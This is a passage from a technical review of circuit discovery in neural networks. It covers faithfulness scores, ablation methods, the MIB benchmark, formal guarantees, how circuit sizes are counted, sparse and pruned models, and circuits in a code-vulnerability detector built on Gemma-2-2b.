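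Average scores could therefore be misleading if a detector's circuit fails on one rare type of flaw. Testing for this takes a fair number of examples, and the running example has only 472 functions. By uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's formula, 1,282 independent samples are enough for the sample's 96th percentile to be an upper bound on the true 95th percentile with 95% probability.

### Statistical tests of known circuits

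A score of 87% does not show whether a circuit is good enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the ideal properties of a circuit into three pass-or-fail tests.

For *equivalence*, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs, within a tolerance of ten percentage points. The *independence* test ablates the circuit and runs the rest of the model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the performance of the rest on an input should be statistically independent of the full model's. The *minimality* test adds a random path to the circuit and measures the effect of removing one of the new edges, which presumably do nothing useful. Removing any of the circuit's own edges should have a larger effect than removing most of the new ones.

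They applied the tests to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, and to two in transformers compiled from known programs.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Supplying the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
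| Giving a valid end year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test are the only two from GPT-2 Small, and the others come from much smaller models. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the name circuit's edges and about half of the end-year circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness.

These circuits were still far better than chance. The name and end-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four circuits also did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. However, passing equivalence or independence means only that the test found no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

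### Can a better score pick a worse circuit?

The 2024 studies showed that a circuit's score depends on the method. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ranking of circuits does too, which matters more for a search that has to choose among them. They took published circuits for four language tasks and known circuits in ten small models, and made rivals of the same size by swapping some parts for others. They scored each circuit by KL divergence and measured on new inputs how well its answers matched the model's (or, for the task of predicting end years, how often its answers were valid). A misranking is a pair in which the circuit with the better KL divergence score does worse on the new inputs.

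Misrankings occurred on all 14 tasks, even with resample ablation. On the end-year task, scoring with resample ablation misranked 4.4% of pairs of altered circuits, and scoring with zero ablation misranked 53.4%. In the pairs misranked with zero ablation, the higher-ranked circuit did about 26 percentage points worse on average. Mean ablation was not consistently better or worse than zero ablation. Geng and colleagues also compared circuits that ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a learned-mask method had found for the four language tasks. KL divergence with resample ablation misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of these pairs, depending on the method.

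Their explanation is that ablation changes the input to the remaining parts. A circuit can then score well because it handles the replacement values, rather than because it resembles what the model normally does. As evidence, they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected misrankings, and 96 of the misrankings reversed.

Geng and colleagues also used resample ablation to obtain the circuits' answers on the new inputs, so some of the extra misrankings under zero and mean ablation may only reflect a disagreement between two kinds of ablation. The misrankings under resample ablation are harder to dismiss, though divergence and agreement measure different things and would sometimes rank circuits differently under any method.

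### Tests against known answers

Researchers can avoid choosing a score by testing a search on compiled transformers, whose circuits are already known. They make these transformers with a compiler called Tracr.

However, the correct circuit can still depend on the ablation. One Tracr program computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. An edge from the input to an attention head carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical value, so the edge can be left out.

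ACDC had seemed to do poorly on compiled transformers with resample ablation because Conmy and colleagues compared its circuits with the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under resample ablation as the correct answer, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

Compiled weights also look unlike trained ones. As a compromise, *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers, each trained to carry out a known circuit. ACDC found the true circuits in these models much better than learned masks did, and about as well as EAP-IG. The models are very small and each performs only one algorithm, so success on them may not carry over to a general model like Gemma-2-2b, and failure would be more informative. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight more pairs of models and tasks, and uses known circuits to train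 a network that predicts the circuits of unseen models.

### The MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) compares search methods on ordinary language models as well. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition that used it. MIB's tasks are supplying a name, doing arithmetic, and answering school science questions and multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. Its four models include GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b, the model in the running example. None of the tasks is detection, though the multiple-choice questions require choosing among a few fixed answers.

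Each method supplies nine circuits, with limits on their size ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the model. MIB computes the normalised score f of each circuit and combines them into two summaries. If Cₖ is the circuit with a share k of the model's edges, the summaries are

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

In practice, each integral is a sum over the nine sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards a circuit for favouring the right answer, even if it does so more strongly than the full model. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises departures from the full model in either direction, so the best score is 0.

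The toy detector shows how CMD and CPR can differ. Suppose one method adds parts in the order a, b, c, d and another in the order a, b, d, c. Under zero ablation, the normalised scores are 0.75, 1.00, 1.13 and 1.00 for the first order, and 0.75, 1.00, 0.88 and 1.00 for the second. With each circuit size weighted equally, CMD is 0.09 for both orders. CPR is 0.97 for the first and 0.91 for the second, because the first adds d, which pushes towards "safe", last. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding parts that help the model do well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does.

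*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes CMD, arguing that a method that correctly finds strong negative parts will add them early, which lowers f and worsens its CMD score.

The competition's results on a private test set give the most complete standings. The table shows some of the CMD scores.

| Method | Name, GPT-2 Small | Name, Gemma-2-2b | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
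|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Filtered edges | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.45 | Not entered |

"Filtered edges" is a competition entry that starts from EAP-IG scores and drops edges whose effect changes sign from one sample of the data to another. It then chooses a mixture of helpful edges and strong edges of either sign. It did very well on most of its tasks, but badly on multiple choice with Llama. An entry that averaged the scores of four methods had the highest CPR on the name task in GPT-2 Small, at 2.43 against 1.85 for EAP-IG. A CPR that far above 1 means the entry's circuits favoured the right name much more strongly than the full model does.

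Newer methods have improved on some of these results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, which changes how gradients pass back through the network, had the best CMD on three of five tasks with Llama-3.1 and the second best on the other two. In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues trained a method called JuntaLearner to choose sets of parts that matter together. On MIB's public test set, its circuits had better CMD than those of MAttr, another recent method. These comparisons use different baselines and test sets, so no single method is clearly best.

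Vaidyanathan and colleagues also criticise the summaries. Because both weight sizes evenly, the range from 1% to 2% of the model counts no more than the range from 50% to 51%, by which point almost any method has recovered the behaviour. Their alternative gives more weight to small circuits. They also add a score for necessity, which they call kill:

kill = (m(M) − m(M without C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

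In the toy detector with resample ablation, swapping *a* lowers the score from 4.0 to 1.0, so kill is 3.0 / 3.2 = 0.94. This equals the faithfulness score because the detector is a plain sum. In a real network, another part may take over when the circuit is ablated, which lowers kill. A further score, net, subtracts from kill the average damage that ablating the circuit does to other tasks. A circuit made of parts that every task needs would have a high kill score but a low net score.

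*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, lets researchers run many of these checks together. It connects 13 search algorithms to six kinds of diagnostic and accepts users' own datasets, which should make it easier to score a circuit for an actual detection task.

### Guarantees instead of samples

All of the scores so far come from a finite set of inputs, so a circuit may fail on an input that nobody tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit stays close to its model throughout a continuous region. For images, the region contains every picture whose pixels differ from those of a given picture by no more than a small amount. If Z is the union of these regions, the guarantee is that

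‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

where f_C(z) is the circuit's output, f_G(z) is the full network's, and δ is a chosen tolerance.

To prove this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that takes a single image and produces both outputs. A verification program calculates limits on how far apart the outputs can be anywhere in the region. A second guarantee covers every set of replacement values that the ablated parts could take on inputs in the region, rather than only zeros or averages.

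They tested the method on four small vision networks. In the digit network, the nodes were single neurons. In the others, they were convolutional filters, which are small grids of weights that a network slides across an image. For comparison, they ran the same greedy search but checked circuits on sampled images instead of using a proof. The proven circuits always stayed within the tolerance across the whole region, and the table shows how often the circuits from sampling did.

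| Images | Circuits from sampling that held | Average size, sampled | Average size, proven | Average time, sampled | Average time, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 3 min |

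The proven circuits are only slightly larger, so the main drawback is the computing time they require. Results were similar for replacement values. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation, depending on the dataset, held up across the full range.

Hadad and colleagues also separate several meanings of "minimal". A circuit is quasi-minimal if it is faithful and contains at least one part whose removal would make it unfaithful. It is locally minimal if it is faithful and removing any single part would make it unfaithful. Suppose a circuit of the toy detector counts as faithful when its clean score is within 0.25 of 4.0. Under resample ablation, the whole detector is quasi-minimal, because removing a lowers the score to 1.0. It is not locally minimal, because it would stay faithful if we removed b, c or d. The circuit containing only a is locally minimal.

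Even a locally minimal circuit can be larger than necessary. Under zero ablation, removing any one part of the toy detector changes the score by at least 0.5, so the whole detector is locally minimal. But removing c and d together leaves the score at 4.0, because their contributions cancel. A circuit is subset-minimal if no group of its parts can be removed without making it unfaithful. A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest faithful circuit.

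Stronger forms of minimality take more work to establish. For a network with n parts, a binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of checks that grows with log n. Ensuring that a circuit is locally minimal can take a number of checks that grows with n², which matters when each check is a proof.

A single greedy pass is enough for subset-minimality if adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The toy detector violates this condition, because a and b together score 4.0 but adding c raises the score to 4.5. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if a circuit must satisfy both guarantees at once, provided that the replacement values cover at least the same inputs and can be mixed freely.

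Verification programs cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, so no such proof is available for a code detector built on a language model. The right region is also less clear for code than for images, because changing one character in a C function can introduce a security flaw, while a slightly altered photograph of a traffic sign still shows the same sign.

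## How small are circuits, and as a fraction of what?

Researchers can make almost any circuit smaller by accepting a worse match with the full model, so a circuit's size means little without its faithfulness score. A percentage also needs a unit and a total. "5% of Gemma-2-2b" could mean 12 of its 234 components, 5% of the connections between them, or 5% of its roughly two billion weights. These could be very different circuits.

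### One circuit, four percentages

The name circuit's share of GPT-2 Small varies widely depending on what is counted. Wang and colleagues kept 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%. They also left all twelve MLP blocks switched on, so the circuit has 38 of the model's 156 components, or 24%. Conmy and colleagues wrote out the same circuit as a graph with 1,041 edges, about 3% of the total.

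The circuit's share of the network is largest when measured by weights. Each MLP block has as many weights as 24 heads, so the network's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks together have as many weights as 144 + 12 × 24 = 432 heads. The circuit's 26 heads and 12 MLP blocks have as many as 26 + 288 = 314 heads, or 73% of the total.

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. The share of heads indicates how few places a researcher has to look to see information move between tokens. The share of weights indicates how much smaller a standalone copy of the circuit would be than the full network. Nearly every circuit looks tiny when measured as a share of edges, because a circuit with a tenth of the nodes, and every edge between them, has only about a hundredth of the edges.

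This circuit's score also varies with the ablation method. Wang and colleagues got 87% with mean ablation. When Conmy and colleagues replaced activations in the rest of the network with corrupted values, the circuit's logit difference was 3.24 against the model's 4.11, or 79%.

### Sizes that researchers have reported

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, reported circuits with 0.4%, 5.5% and 31.3% of the nodes on three language tasks. Their method splits each activation x into two parts:

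x = β + γ

The method splits the output of the head under study into two parts: γ, its average, and β, its difference from that average on the current input. It then uses fixed rules to track both parts through the later layers, and ranks a head highly if its β is large compared with γ at the nodes that matter. This takes seconds, while ACDC often takes hours.

The three percentages have different denominators. The 5.5% is about 8 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, on the end-year task, with every MLP block left on. The 31.3% is 10 of 32 heads in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation and has no MLP blocks. (The published list of those ten heads names one of them twice, so the true number may be nine.)

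The 0.4% figure is for the name task and counts each head separately at every token position. In a 15-token sentence, GPT-2 Small has 144 × 15 = 2,160 such nodes, and 0.4% of them is about nine. If those nine nodes belonged to nine different heads, the circuit would use 6% of the model's heads, slightly more than the end-year circuit does.

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. They used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On average, a circuit with 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's performance on a question. In the notation of the previous section, their score is

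1 − min( |m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(∅)| , 1 )

Wu and Barez's score is 1 if the circuit matches the model exactly, and overshooting lowers it as much as undershooting by the same amount. The usual normalised score is unreliable on single questions. On one marketing question, the right answer's lead over the average wrong answer was −0.04 in the full model, −0.16 on the corrupted question and 0.10 in the circuit. The normalised score was above 2, while Wu and Barez's score was 0.

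The rest of this section examines two other results in the table: a circuit from a language model that Gao and colleagues trained to have few connections, and circuits from an image classifier in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026). Only the image circuits are detectors in the sense used here.

| Task and model | Source | Circuit | Share of what | Faithfulness reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End year, GPT-2 Small | Conmy and colleagues | 68 edges | 0.2% of about 32,000 edges | None given with the count |
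| End year, GPT-2 Small | Hsu and colleagues | About 8 heads | 5.5% of 144 heads | 93% of the model's score; 98% of answers right |
| Name, GPT-2 Small | Hsu and colleagues | Heads at single positions | 0.4% of head-position pairs | Better than 80% of random circuits with up to about 60% of the nodes |
| Python documentation, four-layer model | Hsu and colleagues | 10 heads | 31.3% of 32 heads | 88% of the model's score; 57% of answers right |
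| True-or-false expressions, CodeLlama-13B | Bhaskar and colleagues | Under 1,600 edges | Under 0.04% of 3.88 million edges | About the model's accuracy |
| One exam question, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Wu and Barez | About 5,000 edges | 1.3% of 386,713 edges | About 60% |
| One image class, DeiT-III | Zhang | About 11,100 nodes | 15.0% of 74,160 nodes | Agreement of 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect |
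| Closing a quotation, weight-sparse model | Gao and colleagues | 12 nodes, 9 edges | No share given | Task done almost perfectly |

For the end-year task, one circuit contains 0.2% of the edges and another contains 5.5% of the heads. The standalone model that García-Carrasco and colleagues cut out for the same task kept about 17% of the parameters. These are different circuits, but most of the difference between the percentages comes from counting edges, heads or parameters.

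The percentages in the last column are also not directly comparable. Hsu and colleagues' documentation circuit keeps 88% of the model's average logit difference but answers only 57% of the examples correctly, while the full model answers all of them correctly. The average can stay high even when the circuit gets many individual examples wrong. For the end-year task, they report a fully ablated score of −2.095, which must be a mistake because the score is a difference between two probabilities and cannot fall below −1. The same number appears in their results for the documentation task, so it was probably copied from there. Without a valid ablated score to use as a baseline, the 93% in the table is just the circuit's score divided by the model's.

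For the same task as the 68-edge circuit, Conmy and colleagues score a larger circuit of 262 edges, which earlier researchers had traced by hand. It reached a probability difference of 72%, compared with 84% for the full model.

A circuit's reported size can depend as much on how good the search was as on how simple the mechanism is. On MMLU's astronomy questions, Wu and Barez found that circuits from EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or 26% of the model, before they beat randomly chosen edges. They found much smaller circuits by also searching on paraphrases of the question and keeping the best result. A published size is therefore the size of the smallest circuit that a particular search found at a given level of faithfulness, and a smaller one may exist. The same is true of the 16.1% and the under 1% that studies of working detectors have reported.

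Circuit size also depends on the range of inputs. A circuit for one exam question only has to produce one answer, while a circuit for the code detector has to work on hundreds of functions with different flaws. If each function relied on somewhat different edges, the circuit would need to include all of those edges.

### Training a model to have small circuits

In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every channel (one position in the vector) of the residual stream. A single concept can then spread over many channels and neurons. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an attempt to prevent this by changing the model instead of the method of searching for circuits. They trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero,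 so each neuron can use only a few channels.

After each step, the training procedure kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The models started out dense, and in most runs the number of nonzero weights fell gradually over the first half of training. The procedure also let only about a quarter of activations be nonzero at each point in the network. The training data was Python code written by other language models.

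They then extracted a circuit for each of their 20 tasks, which are choices between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as ending a list with one closing bracket or two. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. They mean-ablated every node outside the circuit. They also rescaled the circuit's final scores, because the pruned models were often badly calibrated.

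The comparison used a dense model and a sparse model that predicted code equally well overall. The sparse model's circuits were, on average, about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given target task loss.

The 16-fold figure counts edges, the nonzero weights between nodes in the circuit, which favours sparse models. Suppose a circuit has 100 neurons that read from 100 channels. In a dense model, that makes 10,000 edges. If only one weight in 16 were nonzero, the same neurons and channels would have 625 edges, 16 times fewer. The figure therefore doesn't show how much smaller the circuits are in nodes. The individual circuits that Gao and colleagues traced by hand are better evidence, because some of them are tiny whether measured in nodes or edges.

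### A circuit with nine edges

The clearest example is the circuit that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with. In effect, the circuit detects which kind opened the string.

It relies on one attention head. A head computes a query at the current token and a key at each token it can look back to. It then copies information, called the value, mostly from the tokens whose keys match the query best.

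The circuit works in two stages. In the first MLP block, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark and write two signals into the residual stream. One signal is positive for both single and double marks, so it indicates the start of a quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

In layer 10, the attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last token is nearly the same for every input, so the head attends to wherever a quotation began and copies the second signal from there to the end of the text. The model closes the string with a double quotation mark if that signal is positive and a single one if it is negative.

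The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues checked the constant query by fixing it at one value on all of the training text, which did less than a fifth of the damage of deleting it. On ordinary code, the signal the head writes was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, but they chose this node as an especially clean example.

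The circuit's main parts (the two neurons, the channel for matching queries with keys, and the value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may serve other tasks, but they are few enough that someone could inspect them all.

The circuit for choosing between one and two closing brackets has 7 nodes and 4 edges in its simplified form. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to mean a nested list. The simplified form leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Gao and colleagues removed some parts that looked redundant and scaled up others to compensate, so the small size is partly due to editing by hand.

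Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit to correctly predict two errors in the full, unpruned model. If the model averages over all the text, a stray open bracket in an earlier comment should make it add one bracket too many, and a very long list should dilute the signal until it adds too few. The model made both errors. This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score on the original examples, because Gao and colleagues predicted the errors before testing for them.

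### Necessity and cost

Running a circuit alone tests whether it is sufficient for a task. Gao and colleagues also tested whether circuits are necessary, by ablating a circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the network intact. The model did far worse on the tasks, even though its circuits are a tiny fraction of its nodes. This suggests that no other part of the network fully replaced the ablated nodes.

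They do not regard their circuits as fully faithful. A stricter test would replace each node outside the circuit with any value it takes during training, instead of its average, and this test was much harder for their early circuits to pass.

If the total number of weights stays fixed, allowing fewer of them to be nonzero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions, because the same connections can be spread over more neurons. But a wider model needs more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as dense models of similar ability.

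This is partly because graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but gain little from zeros scattered at random. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. They also had difficulty scaling these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and Gemma-2-2b has far more.

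Most people who want to understand a detector already have a dense one, so Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with small layers called bridges that convert the activations of one into those of the other. They found the node in the sparse model that distinguishes double from single quotation marks, changed its value, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These experiments used small four-layer models. They suggest that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a similar way to the sparse one, but don't show that it has a nine-edge circuit.

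### Pruning an existing classifier

Pruning produces a sparse model with much less compute, since it starts from a model that already works. Zhang tested whether it also gives smaller circuits, using DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For each of 100 categories, such as "American alligator", Zhang extracted a class circuit. The circuit is a detector for that category, because it has to reproduce whether the full model chooses the category for a given photograph.

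Zhang removed either 70% or 90% of the weights. The main pruning method, Wanda, multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the smallest products. Zhang then trained the pruned models for two more passes over the data to recover some of the lost accuracy. Because further training can itself change a model, Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same training as a control.

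Zhang found the circuits by adapting Gao and colleagues' learned masks, with mean ablation for everything outside the circuit. Zhang changed the method to train each circuit to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and to limit how far the network could amplify the signals that remain after ablation. Jacob Drori had found this amplification problem when replicating Gao and colleagues' work.

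Circuits of different models need to be compared at the same faithfulness. Zhang measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which the circuit and the model agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each chooses the category. For the useless circuit in the previous section, which labels every function safe, pₒ and pₑ are both 95%, so κ is 0.

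For each category, Zhang took the model whose circuit had the lowest κ and trimmed the other models' circuits until they reached roughly the same value. These values averaged 0.69. The dense model's alligator circuit, for instance, shrank from 16.7% to 15.8% of the nodes. The table gives results for models that Zhang retrained on labelled images.

| | Dense model | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
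|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the whole model | 83.7% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Circuit's share of nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Weights in the circuit, relative to the dense model | 1 | About 1/3 | About 1/9 |
| Circuit's share of the weights that remain | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The pruned circuits have about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's circuits. But pruning removed weights from the whole network, and the circuits make up at least as large a share of the remaining weights. They are also slightly larger than the dense model's circuits when measured in nodes. The control model's circuits grew too, by 0.24 percentage points, so retraining explains some but not all of the increase.

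Mean ablation may exaggerate the growth, because pruned models are more fragile. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their averages, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned models about half, and the 90%-pruned models almost none. A fragile model might need a larger circuit just to keep its accuracy under ablation. With resample ablation on 20 categories, the increase persisted at 70% pruning but was too small to distinguish from zero at 90%. Neither result suggests that pruning made the circuits smaller.

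The 15.0% figure depends on the penalty that the search applies to each node. On 20 categories, raising that penalty fourfold reduced the dense model's circuits from 20.6% of the nodes to 7.5%, though how closely the circuits matched the model was not held fixed. The pruned models' circuits were larger than the dense model's at every penalty setting, so the comparison is more reliable than the 15.0% itself.

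The 15.0% also mixes units. Some of the 74,160 nodes are single neurons or channels, while others are the entire query, key or value of an attention head. If we count only attention heads and MLP neurons, the dense circuits contain 7.3% of them. The same detectors use 7.3%, 15.0% or 22.8% of the network, depending on whether we count heads and neurons, all nodes, or weights.

### Putting weights back

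Zhang then tested whether these circuits contain what each category depends on. The test starts with a model that has had 70% of its weights pruned and has not been retrained. Pruning harms some categories much more than others. The damage to a category is the average drop in the log probability the model gives the correct answer, taken over photographs of that category.

Next, Zhang restored the original values of deleted weights that connected two nodes in the category's circuit, as extracted from the dense model before pruning. The rest of the network stayed pruned. For comparison, Zhang restored the same number of weights from the circuits of other categories, and from random sets of nodes. Zhang also tried restoring weights outside the circuit that were in the same layers and that the pruning method had ranked as equally important.

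Restoring weights in a category's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda pruning, summed over the 100 categories. The restored weights were about 3.6% of the weights in the network's blocks. Restoring any of the comparison sets undid no more than 42%. When Zhang matched the number of weights restored exactly within each layer and level of importance, restoring weights in the category's own circuit undid 94% of the damage, and restoring weights outside it undid 8%.

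Pruning reduced the model's accuracy most on alligators, from 92% to 48%. Accuracy returned to 92% when Zhang restored the alligator circuit. By the stricter measure of log-probability, restoring that circuit undid 79% of the damage, compared with 28% for the circuits of other categories.

Any method for finding weights relevant to alligators might work as well as using circuits, so Zhang ranked the deleted weights by five importance scores computed from photographs of each category, without a circuit. The weights chosen by the best score undid 65% of the damage from Wanda, and a fresh sample of weights from the circuits undid 95%.

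The result of the restoration test is good evidence that the circuits contain much of what each category needs. The search found the circuits by ablating nodes in an intact model, while the restoration test used a different kind of damage and photographs that the search had not used. Categories with larger circuits in the dense model also tended to lose more accuracy from heavy pruning.

But the test doesn't show that the other 85% of the nodes are unused. Every restored model still uses the weights that survived pruning, both inside and outside the circuit. Restoring the circuit of another category also helps somewhat, as we would expect if the circuits share parts.

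### Why the two results can both be right

Part of the apparent conflict comes from the units counted. Gao and colleagues count edges, which are individual nonzero weights. By a similar count, Zhang's pruned models also have much smaller circuits. Zhang's negative result is about nodes, for which Gao and colleagues give no overall comparison with dense models.

The two studies also removed weights at different stages. Gao and colleagues removed them during training, so the models could organise their computation around the few connections that remained. Zhang removed them from a trained model, and the brief retraining afterwards may not have been enough to reorganise a computation that had developed with all the weights available. Zhang proposes this explanation but did not test it. A direct test would be to train the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch and extract its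 class circuits.

The sparsity and the tasks also differ. Zhang kept 10% or 30% of the weights, while Gao and colleagues' sparsest models kept about 0.1%. Choosing between two quotation marks depends on one earlier token, while recognising an alligator means telling it apart from 999 other categories in varied photographs. Detecting vulnerabilities is probably more like recognising an alligator, since security flaws take many forms and often depend on several lines of code.

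Pruning an existing detector is therefore unlikely to reduce the number of nodes that someone has to understand, even if it removes most of the weights. Rewriting the trained weights in terms of new units may be more promising. Zhang cites work by Yan and colleagues, who expressed the weights of pretrained language models as products of sparse matrices and found smaller circuits at the same faithfulness. The new units may separate the model's tasks more cleanly than the original neurons and channels, which pruning keeps.

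## What have circuit studies found inside working detectors?

Few researchers have looked for circuits in networks that people would ordinarily call detectors. The main attempts concern machine-written text, faked photographs of faces and flaws in code. Each links detection to a small share of a network: under 1% for text, 20% for faces and 16% for code. These percentages come from very different procedures, and none is the size of a circuit tested by ablating everything else in the original network.

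### Flaws in code

Al Atiiq and colleagues took their 472 functions from PrimeVul, a public dataset of C and C++ code. They analyzed Gemma-2-2b with Circuit Tracer, which replaces the model's MLP blocks with transcoders. These are extra networks that imitate the blocks using many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Circuit Tracer then uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to the answer.

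Their main claim concerns attention heads. They scored each head by how differently it attends to flawed and safe functions:

(m_V − m_S) + 0.5 · (H_S − H_V)

Here m is the head's largest attention weight, and H is the entropy of its attention, which is higher when attention spreads over more tokens. V marks an average over flawed functions that the model labelled correctly, and S marks an average over safe ones. A negative score means the head attends more sharply in safe functions.

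The five top-ranked heads had negative scores, between −0.49 and −0.41. Al Atiiq and colleagues call these heads "safety detectors". They conclude that the model detects signs of safe code, such as bounds checks, and outputs "vulnerable" when it detects none.

But the score measures how sharply a head attends, not what it attends to, and function length alone could produce the same result. A head's attention weights at each token add up to 1, so in a longer function the head tends to spread them over more tokens, which lowers the peak and raises the entropy. If the flawed functions were longer, a head like this would get a negative score whether or not it detected bounds checks.

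Flawed functions in PrimeVul tend to be longer. When Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the training functions into fifths by length in *Mitigating fix reversal*, the share with a flaw rose from 0.27% in the shortest fifth to 9.38% in the longest. Al Atiiq and colleagues do not report matching their flawed and safe functions by length.

Length may also explain the differences in activity that Al Atiiq and colleagues measured. They counted the nonzero activations in each layer and found averages of roughly 25,000 to 220,000 for flawed functions, against 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. An MLP block in this model outputs only 2,304 numbers per token, so counts this high must be totals over many tokens. A longer function would have a higher count even if the model processed every token in the same way. They also use these counts to argue that different kinds of flaw have different circuits.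 Flaws in concurrent code, for example, produced about 70% more activity than memory errors, but only nine functions had concurrency flaws.

A detector's verdicts can depend on length too. Bian and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT, a smaller code model, on PrimeVul and tested it on 133 pairs of functions, each a flawed function and its longer, fixed version. CodeBERT gave the flawed version the higher probability of being vulnerable in only 12% of pairs. When they padded the flawed version with comments, which don't affect what a program does, until it was longer than the fixed version by the same margin, the figure rose to 91%. A circuit that reproduced CodeBERT's verdicts would have to include whatever in the network responds to length. Whether Gemma-2-2b's verdicts also depend on length is unknown.

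### Ablations in the code detector

Al Atiiq and colleagues also ablated parts of Gemma-2-2b, using mean ablation for whole layers and zero ablation for neurons and heads.

| Ablated part | Flawed functions still labelled vulnerable | Safe functions still labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
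| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The model starts at 100% because Al Atiiq and colleagues kept only functions it had labelled correctly. The percentages fit a set of 83 flawed and 222 safe functions. If those are all of its correct answers, the model caught only 35% of the 236 flawed functions, and the fall from 100% to 6% applies only to those 83.

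Selecting correct answers also means that any disturbance can only lower the score, even one that just adds noise. A fair test would compare these ablations with similar ones elsewhere, such as in other layers or random sets of 20 neurons. Al Atiiq and colleagues report no such controls, and the four layers they ablated were all near peaks in the activity counts.

The result for the 20 neurons is the most informative because they are a tiny share of the thousands in the layer. Al Atiiq and colleagues chose them because they were more active on flawed functions than on safe ones. Ablating them reversed about half of the correct "vulnerable" labels but only 6% of the correct "safe" labels. Ablating 20 random neurons would probably do much less damage, but this is a guess without that control experiment.

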